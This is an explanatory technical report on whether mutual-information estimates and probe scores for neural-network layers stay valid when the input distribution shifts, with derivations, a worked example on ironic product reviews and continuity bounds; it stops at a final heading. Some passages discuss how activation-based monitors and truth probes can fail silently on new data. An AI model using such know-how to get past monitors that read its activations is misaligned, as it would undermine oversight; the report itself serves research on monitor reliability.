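# Do measurements of the information in a neural network's layers hold when the inputs change?

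## What does it mean to measure the information in a layer, and what is covariate shift?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, the layer's activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, often want to know what a particular layer encodes. For example, they may ask whether a language model's activations show if a word is a noun or a verb, or if the statement the model has just read is true. They usually answer with a number, which may be an estimate of mutual information (a quantity from information theory) or the score of a probe, a small model that learns to predict the property from the activations.

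Researchers measure the information in a layer on one collection of inputs and then rely on the result for others. For example, a probe that separates true from false statements in a tidy set of sentences about cities may later be used to monitor real conversations. The measurement can differ there even if the network's weights haven't changed, because it depends on both the network and the inputs. Anyone who builds on such a finding needs to know how much the measurement can change and what a drop would mean.

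### The layer as a function

Let X be the input and f the part of the network from the input to the chosen layer. The layer's representation of the input is the vector Z = f(X). In ordinary use f is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same vector, and all the variation in Z comes from variation in X. Let Y be the property, a label with finitely many values such as true and false. The distribution of inputs and the rule for labelling them then determine the joint distribution of Z and Y.

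Researchers make the measurement on the training distribution, P, and want to use the finding on the deployment distribution, Q. "Training" here refers to the probe, which is usually trained long after the network and on different data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) separates the two datasets in its notation, writing a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probing dataset.

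### Entropy, mutual information and two distances

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A statement that is true with probability 0.5 has 1 bit of uncertainty. One that is true with probability 0.9 has only 0.47 bits, because guessing "true" is usually right.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that another removes, on average:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

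The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and the layer has a single on-off unit that agrees with the label nine times in ten. Then 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions, p and q:

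D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss, in bits, from predicting with q when the truth is p. If the truth is a 90/10 split and the forecaster assumes 50/50, the extra loss is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023, *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*).

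Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0.4 between the 90/10 and 50/50 splits. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, so it is convenient for bounding how much a measurement can change.

### Information about the property

The natural measure of what a layer encodes about a property Y is I(Z;Y), the mutual information between the layer's activations Z and Y. Because Z is computed from the input X alone, it cannot contain more information about Y than X does. This bound, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), is the data processing inequality.

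Computing I(Z;Y) exactly would require the true probability of each label given each activation vector, and the vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A probe supplies a substitute. It outputs its own probabilities q(y|z), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over labelled examples. That loss splits in two:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + average of D(P(y|z)‖q(y|z))

The second term is the probe's error, which cannot be negative, so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The bound tightens as the probe improves.

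Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits in their data, and the best probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so they estimated that the layer holds at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. Basque and Marathi tags both had an entropy of 3.17 bits, but probes on the same network left 0.36 bits unexplained in Basque and 0.76 in Marathi. This difference could come from the probes rather than from how much the network encodes about each language's grammar, because the Basque probe learned from 72,869 words and the Marathi probe from 2,997, and a worse probe lowers the estimate just as a worse layer does.

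Pimentel and colleagues used the theory to argue, more radically, that a perfect probe would measure something about language but nothing about the network if the network gives every sentence a different representation. Each representation would then identify its sentence, so it would hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does.

They had to assume that no two sentences give the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most current language models. With random initial weights, smooth activation functions and any finite number of gradient descent steps, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no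 identical vectors. Exceptions have to be engineered, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings. The theorem's use for probing is limited because the vector at an earlier token depends only on the text up to that point, so it cannot identify what comes afterwards.

### Information about the input

Some researchers have measured I(X;Z) instead, the information a layer keeps about its whole input, hoping to see networks compress their inputs as they learn. In a deterministic network this quantity is degenerate. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, give the two cases:

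- If the inputs vary continuously, so does Z, and I(X;Z) is infinite. A real number can carry unlimited detail in its later digits.
- If the inputs come from a discrete set, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own vector. Then Z identifies X, and I(X;Z) equals H(X), whatever the network has learned.

Published curves showed a layer's information about its input falling during training, but those studies had sorted each neuron's output into bins before computing the information. In the example that Goldfeld and colleagues re-examined, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value is 12 bits throughout training, and the binned estimate rises towards it as the bins shrink. The binned estimates reflected clustering, the tendency of the layer's outputs for inputs of the same class to move closer together. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes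 that such estimates give a geometric picture.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful again by adding random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart. A digit classifier made 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, so a little noise did not reduce its accuracy. However, the measured information then depends on the noise level, and most networks in use have no such noise.

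### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to get out. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix this by naming the reader in advance. One chooses a family V of permitted probes, for example all linear classifiers, and defines

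H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest cross-entropy that probes in V can reach

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to the layer. This is usable information, or V-information. The family must include probes that ignore the layer, which keeps the quantity from going below zero. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If Y is a continuous quantity and V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, it becomes the familiar R² of linear regression, up to a scale factor.

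Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so computation can increase it. For example, suppose a layer records two facts about sentences such as "Paris is not in Spain". Unit a is on if the city belongs to the country, and unit b is on if the sentence contains "not". The label is whether the sentence is true, which happens when exactly one unit is on. If all four combinations are equally common, a and b together determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither unit alone helps predict the label, and the linear probe with the lowest loss ignores both and always gives a probability of one half. The linear usable information is therefore zero. If the next layer also computes the product of a and b, a linear probe can recover the label completely. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is still 1 bit.

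Real networks show the same pattern. Choi and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate how much information about word identity each layer of a 24-layer speech model holds. The estimate peaked in the middle layers, although the true information can only stay level or fall with depth.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) rejects mutual information as the goal of probing. If each sentence is assigned an arbitrary serial number, that number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but nobody would call it a good representation. The paper also points out that an ordinary probe with cross-entropy loss already estimates usable information for its own family of probes. The objection is persuasive as an account of what probing studies are meant to measure, but mutual information is still useful as the upper limit on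 what any probe can extract, however powerful.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the probe family and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound applies only to the distribution the examples come from, so a large sample from P gives an accurate estimate for P but no guarantee for Q. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose a related approach that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This count reflects both the probe's errors and the effort needed to learn the probe.

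### One network, several numbers

All of these quantities are averages over inputs, so they depend on the input distribution. Full notation would show the distribution as a subscript, with I_P(Z;Y) for the old data and I_Q(Z;Y) for the new. The same goes for a probe's cross-entropy, accuracy and description length. In the discrete case, I(X;Z) depends only on the input distribution, because it equals the entropy of the inputs.

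Suppose a researcher measures the layer with units a and b only on sentences without "not", half of them true. The label now equals a, so linear usable information is 1 bit, up from zero on the mixed data. The network and the meaning of "true" are unchanged, and mutual information is 1 bit on both sets of sentences. If the sentences still lack "not" but true ones are nine times as common as false ones, mutual information drops to 0.47 bits. There is less uncertainty to remove, though the layer still determines whether each sentence is true.

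The claim "this layer contains 1 bit about truth" is therefore incomplete without "on these sentences". *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) similarly argues that a raw probe score can mean different things on different data.

### Covariate shift

Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of the label given the input as it was:

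Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y|x) = P(y|x)

The standard reference on covariate shift is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Its motivating cases include sample surveys whose respondents differ from the population at large. Shimodaira showed that when a model is too simple to capture the true relation, the best correction for large samples is to weight each observation by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely the input is in the target population than in the sampled one. Linear probes are often too simple to capture the true relation.

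In concept shift, by contrast, P(y|x) itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news. The articles can stay the same while the right label changes, because what counts as local depends on where the newspaper is.

A change in the mix of labels may or may not be a covariate shift. Suppose true statements become more common, but the distribution of text within each label stays the same. This is a covariate shift if the text determines the label, because P(y|x) does not change. Otherwise, a text whose label is uncertain is now more likely to be true, so P(y|x) has changed.

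### When the assumption is reasonable

Covariate shift is a safe assumption when a stable rule determines the label from the text. Whether a sentence contains a negation, or whether a sum in it is correct, does not depend on where the sentence came from. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, believe that many if not most real classification problems are of this type, with a single correct label for each input. They name human disagreement as an exception. If one group of annotators marks a borderline comment as toxic three times in ten and another group six times in ten, P(y|x) for that comment differs between their datasets. P(y|x) can also change when the label depends on something outside the text. "The prime minister is a woman" is true in some years and false in others, and whether a user is lying may depend on facts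 outside the conversation.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows both situations in image models. It studies probes that read human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's belly, from a frozen network. Labels for such concepts are scarce, so developers often train the probe on a separate collection of annotated images. The paper treats this as covariate shift, because the images change but the definition of the concept does not. Other developers use images from the task itself and have a second AI model label them. The inputs then match, but the second model may make systematic errors, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Correcting for the inputs cannot fix such errors, because the probability of the label given the image is wrong.

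Data alone can rarely confirm the covariate shift assumption for text. Comparing P(y|x) with Q(y|x) requires inputs that occur under both distributions, and most long prompts in deployment never occurred in the probe's training set. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead matches each distribution's inputs to similar ones in the other and compares their labels, which requires deciding which inputs count as similar. In practice, people usually justify the assumption by using what they know about how the labels were produced.

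### When the network changes too

Under covariate shift, the inputs X change while the network's function f stays fixed. Fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new data, produces a different function f′ and so a different representation, f′(X). Comparing the old model on old data with the new model on new data therefore mixes a change of network with a change of inputs, and an analysis of the inputs alone no longer applies without modification. To separate the two, one can measure the new model first on the old data, which isolates the change of network, and then on the new data. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, is part of the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so it counts as a shift in X.

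*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes monitors that read one model's activations and applies them to another model and to related data at the same time. In its test from one set of mathematics problems to another, the transferred monitor used a coordinate system shared by the two models. It scored 7.4 points higher than a standard probe that stayed on its original model, for which only the problems were new.

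## Why can the measurement change when the network has not?

A frozen probe's score on new data depends on how much information the inputs carry about the property, how much of that information the layer keeps, and how well the probe's rule still fits. All three can change when only the mix of inputs changes. An exact identity separates them, so one can trace a change in the score to its source.

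### The gain of a frozen probe

Let q(y|z) be the probability that a frozen probe gives to label y when the layer's vector is z. Its gain on the deployment distribution Q is the number of bits by which it beats a forecaster who ignores the layer and knows only how common each label is on Q:

gain = H_Q(Y) − cross-entropy of q on Q

The cross-entropy splits in two as before, now with averages over Q:

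cross-entropy = H_Q(Y|Z) + average over Q of D(Q(y|z)‖q(y|z))

Since H_Q(Y) − H_Q(Y|Z) is the mutual information I_Q(Z;Y), the gain is that mutual information minus the probe's error.

The next step compares the layer with the input. The chain rule of information theory gives two ways to count what X and Z together reveal about Y:

I_Q(Z;Y) + I_Q(X;Y|Z) = I_Q(X;Y) + I_Q(Z;Y|X)

The network computes Z from X, so Z adds nothing for someone who already has X, and the last term is zero. That leaves I_Q(Z;Y) = I_Q(X;Y) − I_Q(X;Y|Z). Putting this into the gain gives the identity:

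gain = I_Q(X;Y) − I_Q(X;Y|Z) − average over Q of D(Q(y|z)‖q(y|z))

The old probe's gain equals the information the inputs provide, minus both the information loss and the readout mismatch. The derivation does not assume covariate shift and works for both P and Q.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, proved the same split in a slightly different form. They showed that the divergence between the true label probabilities given the input and the model's predictions is at most the information loss plus a "latent test error", which is the readout mismatch. The two sides are equal when the representation is a deterministic function of the input, as it is here.

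The gain can be negative, even though mutual information cannot, because the readout mismatch has no upper limit. The mismatch becomes very large when the probe gives almost no probability to the correct label. A negative gain means that the old probe is worse than using no probe.

Refitting the probe on Q removes only the readout mismatch. A new probe with no restriction on its form, trained on enough labelled data from Q, learns Q(y|z) and achieves a gain of I_Q(Z;Y). It cannot recover information about Y that the layer discarded or that the inputs never contained.

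Most probes are restricted, usually to linear functions. Even the best linear probe for Q may differ from Q(y|z), so refitting a frozen linear probe on Q may remove only part of its mismatch. Removing the rest would require a richer family of probes. The refitted probe's gain is the usable information on Q, as long as its family includes every constant forecast.

### How covariate shift moves each term

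Covariate shift changes how common each input is but not the label probabilities for any given input. Suppose a comment is either clear, so that its label is certain, or so vague that both labels are equally likely. If the two labels are equally common overall and 10% of comments are vague, the inputs provide 0.9 bits of information about the label. If half of the comments are vague at deployment, they provide only 0.5 bits. Less information is then available to every probe on every layer, but a raw score is not enough to tell that the data are responsible. Garg therefore compares scores with a floor and a ceiling measured on the same data. The mix of labels also matters because it determines the label entropy, H_Q(Y).

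Information loss arises when the layer gives the same vector to inputs with different label probabilities. Under covariate shift one can write it as

I_Q(X;Y|Z) = average over Q of D(P(y|x)‖Q(y|z))

The information a layer loses about the label is what is lost by replacing each input's own label probabilities with the average for all inputs that share its vector. The loss is zero if those inputs all have the same label probabilities. For two inputs with opposite labels, it is largest when they are equally common. A change in how common the inputs are can therefore raise or lower the loss.

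The readout mismatch is above zero on P if the probe fits imperfectly there. It can grow on Q because vectors on which the probe was always poor become more common, or because the correct answer for a given vector has changed, so that Q(y|z) differs from P(y|z).

### Latent concept shift

It may seem that P(y|z) should be as stable as P(y|x), since the layer is a fixed function of the input. But a vector shared by several inputs does not have label probabilities of its own. It has an average of theirs:

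Q(y|z) = Σ P(y|x) Q(x) / Σ Q(x), with both sums over the inputs x for which f(x) = z

The terms P(y|x) stay the same when the input distribution changes from P to Q, but their weights change from P(x) to Q(x). Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give this formula in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* and conclude that the covariate shift assumption can hold for the input but fail for the representation. Only an invertible map, which never merges inputs, rules this out for every pair of input distributions.

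Federici and colleagues call the resulting change latent concept shift and measure it in bits. Their measure pools the examples from both distributions and uses a variable T for the distribution each one came from. Under covariate shift, T gives no further information about the label once the input is known, so I(Y;T|X) = 0. Latent concept shift is I(Y;T|Z), the information T gives about the label when only the layer's vector Z is known. It is above zero when the layer has merged inputs with different label probabilities and the two distributions mix those inputs in different proportions. If Q makes all the inputs that map to one vector more common by the same factor, the average label probability for that vector does not change.

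### An example with four inputs

Consider a layer that records whether the wording of a product review is positive or negative, but does not record irony. The label is 1 if the customer is happy and 0 otherwise. There are four kinds of review:

- a, a sincere complaint, has negative wording and label 0.
- b, ironic grumbling such as "I hate how good this is", has negative wording and label 1.
- c, sincere praise, has positive wording and label 1.
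- d, ironic praise such as "Great, it broke again", has positive wording and label 0.

The layer maps a and b to z = 0, and c and d to z = 1. The input determines the label, so any change in the mix of reviews is a pure covariate shift.

On the training distribution P, a and c have probability 0.45 each and b and d have probability 0.05 each, so 90% of reviews are sincere. A customer is then happy with probability 0.05/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.1 if the review has negative wording, and 0.9 if it has positive wording. A well-fitted probe learns these two probabilities. Its cross-entropy is 0.469 bits, and its gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

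We now apply the probe unchanged to two other distributions. Q1 is uniform, so half of the reviews are ironic. Q2 reverses the proportions of P, so 90% are ironic.

| | P | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a and of c | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Probability of b and of d | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Probability of label 1 given z = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of label 1 given z = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
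| What the inputs reveal, I(X;Y), in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information loss, I(X;Y\|Z), in bits | 0.469 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Information in the layer, I(Z;Y), in bits | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Readout mismatch, in bits | 0 | 0.737 | 2.536 |
| Frozen probe's gain, in bits | 0.531 | −0.737 | −2.005 |
| Frozen probe's accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Under Q1, a review's wording is unrelated to whether the customer is happy. The layer has lost all the information in the reviews about the customer's happiness, so no probe on it could do better than chance. The frozen probe does worse than chance when measured in bits because it is still 90% confident in answers that are right only half the time. Its mismatch is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) = 0.737 bits.

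Under Q2 the layer holds as much information as it did under P, because negative wording now predicts a happy customer as reliably as it used to predict an unhappy one. But the old probe still applies the old rule, so it is wrong 90% of the time. Its mismatch is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.536 bits. Refitting the probe would restore the gain to 0.531 bits under Q2, but would only raise it to zero under Q1.

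Relying on only one of these measurements can lead to a wrong conclusion. Mutual information is 0.531 bits under both P and Q2, so a researcher who looked only at that might wrongly conclude that the finding carried over. The frozen probe scores much worse under Q2 than under Q1, which on its own might wrongly suggest that Q2 had destroyed more of the information.

A shift can also help. If all reviews were sincere, no information would be lost and the frozen probe would be right every time. Its gain would rise to 0.848 bits, short of the full 1 bit only because the probe would still assign a 10% probability to irony.

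### Unlabelled activations can look the same

In all three cases, this layer's activation z is 0 for half of the reviews and 1 for the other half, the probe reports 90% confidence, and half of the customers are happy. Monitoring these quantities separately would therefore not reveal the shift. Detecting it requires either comparing the activations with the labels or examining the reviews themselves, where the share of ironic reviews has risen from 10% to as much as 90%.

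Federici and colleagues' measure leads to the same conclusion. In an equal mix of P and Q2, knowing which distribution a review came from adds 0.531 bits of information about the label if you have only the layer's vector, but none if you have the review itself.

This matters in domain adaptation, where engineers try to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. One popular method trains the network until its activations have the same distribution on both kinds of data, in the hope that a classifier trained on one will then work on the other. Johansson and colleagues describe a case in which this fails completely. The inputs are points in a square, labeled by whether they are in the upper half. Training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment points fill the other two. The representation keeps only the horizontal position, so it has the same distribution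 in training and deployment. A classifier that labels points on the left as upper and points on the right as lower makes no errors in training and is wrong on every point at deployment.

This case is in one way more worrying than the reviews, because the layer loses no information on either distribution. Horizontal position perfectly determines the label both in training and at deployment, but its meaning is reversed. The layer merges training inputs with deployment inputs, so a test on either dataset alone would find nothing missing.

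Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a similar example of failure using inputs on a line. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of that range. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. On the original inputs, the rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct for both. The representation shifts both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1, so each point there has one correct label in training and the opposite one at deployment. Any classifier on this representation therefore has error rates that add up to 1, so reducing its error on the training data increases its error on the new data.

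Sometimes a representation that discards information does better on new data. Federici and colleagues studied images of handwritten digits in which colour strongly predicted the label in the training data, but only because of how the data had been selected. On the test data, models that used only the digit had a lower loss than models that used colour, alone or with the digit. Ignoring colour increases the information loss but removes a larger readout mismatch. The probability of the label given the whole image also changed, so this was not a pure covariate shift, but the same identity applies. Federici and colleagues could compute both terms exactly because colour and digit take only a few values, and they acknowledge that the terms are hard to estimate on real-world data.

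### Real layers rarely merge inputs exactly

The four-input layer has two possible vectors, while a language model's layer has a practically unlimited number. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt, one token at a time, from a layer's activations at every position. They say that quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, is one way different prompts can end up with the same vector.

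Taken literally, the theorem rules out both information loss and latent concept shift at the last token. It also means that a shift in the prompts must change the distribution of the full vectors. But using this would require a probe that treats every vector separately. Such a probe would give no information about prompts outside its training set, because generalising requires treating many different vectors alike.

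A linear probe does so in an extreme way. It reduces the vector to one number, a weighted sum S = w·Z + b, and prompts with nearly equal sums get nearly equal predictions. Since S is also a function of the input, the identity holds with S in place of Z:

gain = I_Q(X;Y) − I_Q(X;Y|S) − average over Q of D(Q(y|s)‖q(y|s))

The gain is the same as before, but the merging now happens in the probe's score. The layer may distinguish sincere reviews from ironic ones even though the weighted sum does not. Then everything in the four-input example applies to S, including the possibility that the scores look the same before and after the shift.

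This version of the identity is familiar from research on calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 60% happen 60% of the time. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a split of a classifier's loss into three parts: an irreducible loss due to chance in the labels, a calibration loss and a grouping loss. The calibration loss is the readout mismatch of the score. The grouping loss is the information lost by giving the same score to inputs with different label probabilities.

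One of their examples shows how a well-calibrated classifier can lose its calibration when the mix of patients changes. The classifier gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which 20% do. If a new clinic sends three patients from the low-risk subgroup for every one from the other, the true rate among patients with that score falls to 40%, so the classifier is no longer calibrated even though no individual's risk has changed.

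Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing inputs with similar scores into regions and comparing how often the label occurs in each. They found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift. They tested whole classifiers rather than probes on a hidden layer, but the same method applies to probes because a probe's score is also a function of the input. A positive result means that inputs with equal scores differ in their label probabilities, a condition latent concept shift requires.

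The same averaging affects probes that read a model's activations partway through its reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict, from the activations so far, whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. From any partial solution, the model has some probability of reaching the right answer. The probe's training target equals that probability only if the activations keep everything in the partial solution that is relevant to the outcome. Otherwise, the target is an average over partial solutions with the same activations. A new mix of problems can then change the average, even if the probability for each partial solution stays the same.

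### A stable relation that the probe cannot express

A restricted probe can fail even if P(y|z) does not change. In the earlier example, the layer has a city unit and a "not" unit, and a sentence is true when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe trained on P, where no sentence contains "not", can learn that a sentence is true exactly when the city unit is on. This rule is correct on P but wrong on every sentence with "not", even though the two units still determine whether a sentence is true in the same way as before.

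Shimodaira's work on covariate shift explains this case. According to the summary in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), if the model family contains the true relation, the same model is best for every input distribution, and ordinary training finds it given enough data. If the family does not contain the true relation, the best approximation depends on which inputs are common, so the best model for P can be very different from the best model for Q. The paper extends the result to more flexible methods, which also converge to an approximation that depends on the input distribution whenever they cannot represent the true relation.

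This suggests using richer probes, but a richer family still cannot distinguish inputs that the layer has merged, or make up for cases missing from the training data. A nonlinear probe could represent the rule "exactly one unit is on", but if its training data contained no sentences with "not", nothing in the data would favor that rule over the shortcut.

For linear probes there is a formula for how much the error grows. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a concept such as shape in two contexts, red objects and blue objects. In each context, the concept direction runs from the average vector for circles to the average vector for squares. If a probe uses the red direction on blue objects, its error is approximately

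error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ)

Here u is the difference between the two blue averages, σ is the spread of the blue scores along the probe's direction, and α is the cosine of the angle between the red and blue directions. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Suppose the classes are separated enough to give a 10% error when the directions coincide (α = 1). With the same separation and spread, the error is 26% at α = 0.5, 50% when the directions are at right angles, and 90% when they are opposite (α = −1), the same as for the frozen probe under Q2. The formula assumes that the blue scores are roughly normal and that the probe's threshold has been moved to the midpoint of the blue classes. A fully frozen probe may make more errors because its threshold is in the wrong place.

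### Misreading in language models

Language models show reversals of this kind. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared linear probes with the models' own answers, which are also a readout of the activations, in six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. For negated statements, probes decoded the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until after the assistant training.

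In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned a model on 2,000 news texts labelled as written by humans or by AI. This improved the model's answers about who wrote newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its answers about chat messages. On the chats, the answers followed a probe trained on news texts in the original model. The labels were all correct, so the reversal came from applying a rule learned on news to a different kind of text.

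Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's own output is correct. On their scale, 1 is the best possible ranking of outputs and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one probe design scored 0.63 when trained on data that matched the test and −0.36 when trained on a single dataset for a different task. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on the same distribution, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information does not disappear, but that its relation to the activations appears to change. In terms of the identity, the main cause is readout mismatch rather than information loss. The result does not settle whether P(y|z) changed or whether the probes were too simple for a relation that stayed the same, because a refitted linear probe would do well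 in either case.

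## How far can mutual information move for a given shift in inputs?

In the example of the four kinds of review, a new mix of inputs left the layer with no information about a property it used to encode well, but that mix was very different from the old one. When the shift in inputs is small, as measured by total variation distance or the density ratio, mutual information can change only slightly. A small shift as measured by the distance between activation vectors does not guarantee this unless the activations are noisy.

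This section assumes covariate shift. Let δ be the total variation distance between the input distributions P and Q, and k the number of labels. The bounds also use the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ:

h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1−δ) log₂(1−δ)

### Total variation distance

The label probabilities for each input are the same under P and Q and add up to 1, so the distance between the joint distributions of input and label is also δ:

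½ Σ |Q(x)P(y|x) − P(x)P(y|x)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)| = δ

When the inputs shift, the joint distribution of layer Z and label Y changes no more in total variation distance than the joint distribution of input X and label Y, because every event involving Z and Y is also an event involving X and Y. This is the data processing inequality for total variation.

If two distributions over k labels are at most δ apart, their entropies differ by at most

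δ log₂(k−1) + h(δ)

This bound holds for δ up to 1 − 1/k. *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) attributes it to the information theorist Imre Csiszár and improves it when the total distance is larger than the change in any single label's probability.

Mutual information also requires a bound on the conditional entropy H(Y|Z). Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that exactly the same expression works:

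|H_Q(Y|Z) − H_P(Y|Z)| ≤ δ log₂(k−1) + h(δ)

"Equivocation" is an older name for conditional entropy. No smaller bound is possible in general. Suppose the layer gives the same output for every input, and every input has the same label under P, while under Q a fraction δ of inputs have other labels, spread evenly. The conditional entropy then rises from zero to exactly the bound.

A slightly weaker version has a short proof. *Continuity bounds for quantum entropies arising from a fundamental entropic inequality* (Audenaert, Bergh and colleagues, 2024) uses this proof for a more general result. Suppose P and Q, the joint distributions of Z and Y, are exactly δ apart. Then they share a part R that accounts for 1−δ of the probability in each. The remainder is A for P and B for Q.

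1. Drawing an example from Q means drawing from R with probability 1−δ and from B otherwise. Knowing which of the two it came from is worth at most h(δ) bits, so H_Q(Y|Z) ≤ (1−δ)H_R(Y|Z) + δH_B(Y|Z) + h(δ).
2. For P, knowing the source cannot increase the uncertainty on average, so H_P(Y|Z) ≥ (1−δ)H_R(Y|Z) + δH_A(Y|Z).
3. Subtracting cancels the common part. The conditional entropy of the label is never below 0 or above log₂ k, so the increase from P to Q is at most δ log₂ k + h(δ). Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit for a decrease.

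In *Sharp continuity of quantum conditional entropy*, Berta, Costa Rico and colleagues (2026) give a new proof of the sharp version that covers every δ. When δ is above 1 − 1/k, the bound stays at log₂ k, which doesn't rule anything out. Their main result settles the corresponding question for quantum systems. They developed the key idea with the help of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

Anyone applying these formulas should check how the source defines distance and which units it uses for entropy. Alhejji and Smith define distance as half the sum of absolute differences, as this report does. Some papers leave out the half, which doubles δ. Berta and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their entropies are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

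Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), adding the two bounds gives

|I_Q(Z;Y) − I_P(Z;Y)| ≤ 2[δ log₂(k−1) + h(δ)]

For two labels, the right-hand side is 2h(δ), which is 0.02 bits at δ = 0.001, 0.16 bits at δ = 0.01 and 0.57 bits at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.11 it reaches 1 bit, the most information a layer can have about a two-valued property, so the bound is uninformative from there on. With more labels, the bound remains informative up to a larger δ. For 17 part-of-speech tags, it stays below the maximum of 4.09 bits until δ is about 0.29.

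The factor of 2 is pessimistic. With two labels, the label entropy can change by the full h(δ) only if one of the distributions has a single label. Mutual information is then zero on that distribution and at most h(δ) on the other, so it changes by at most h(δ). In practice, we often know how common each label is at deployment, and then we need only the bound on H(Y|Z).

### What the bound depends on

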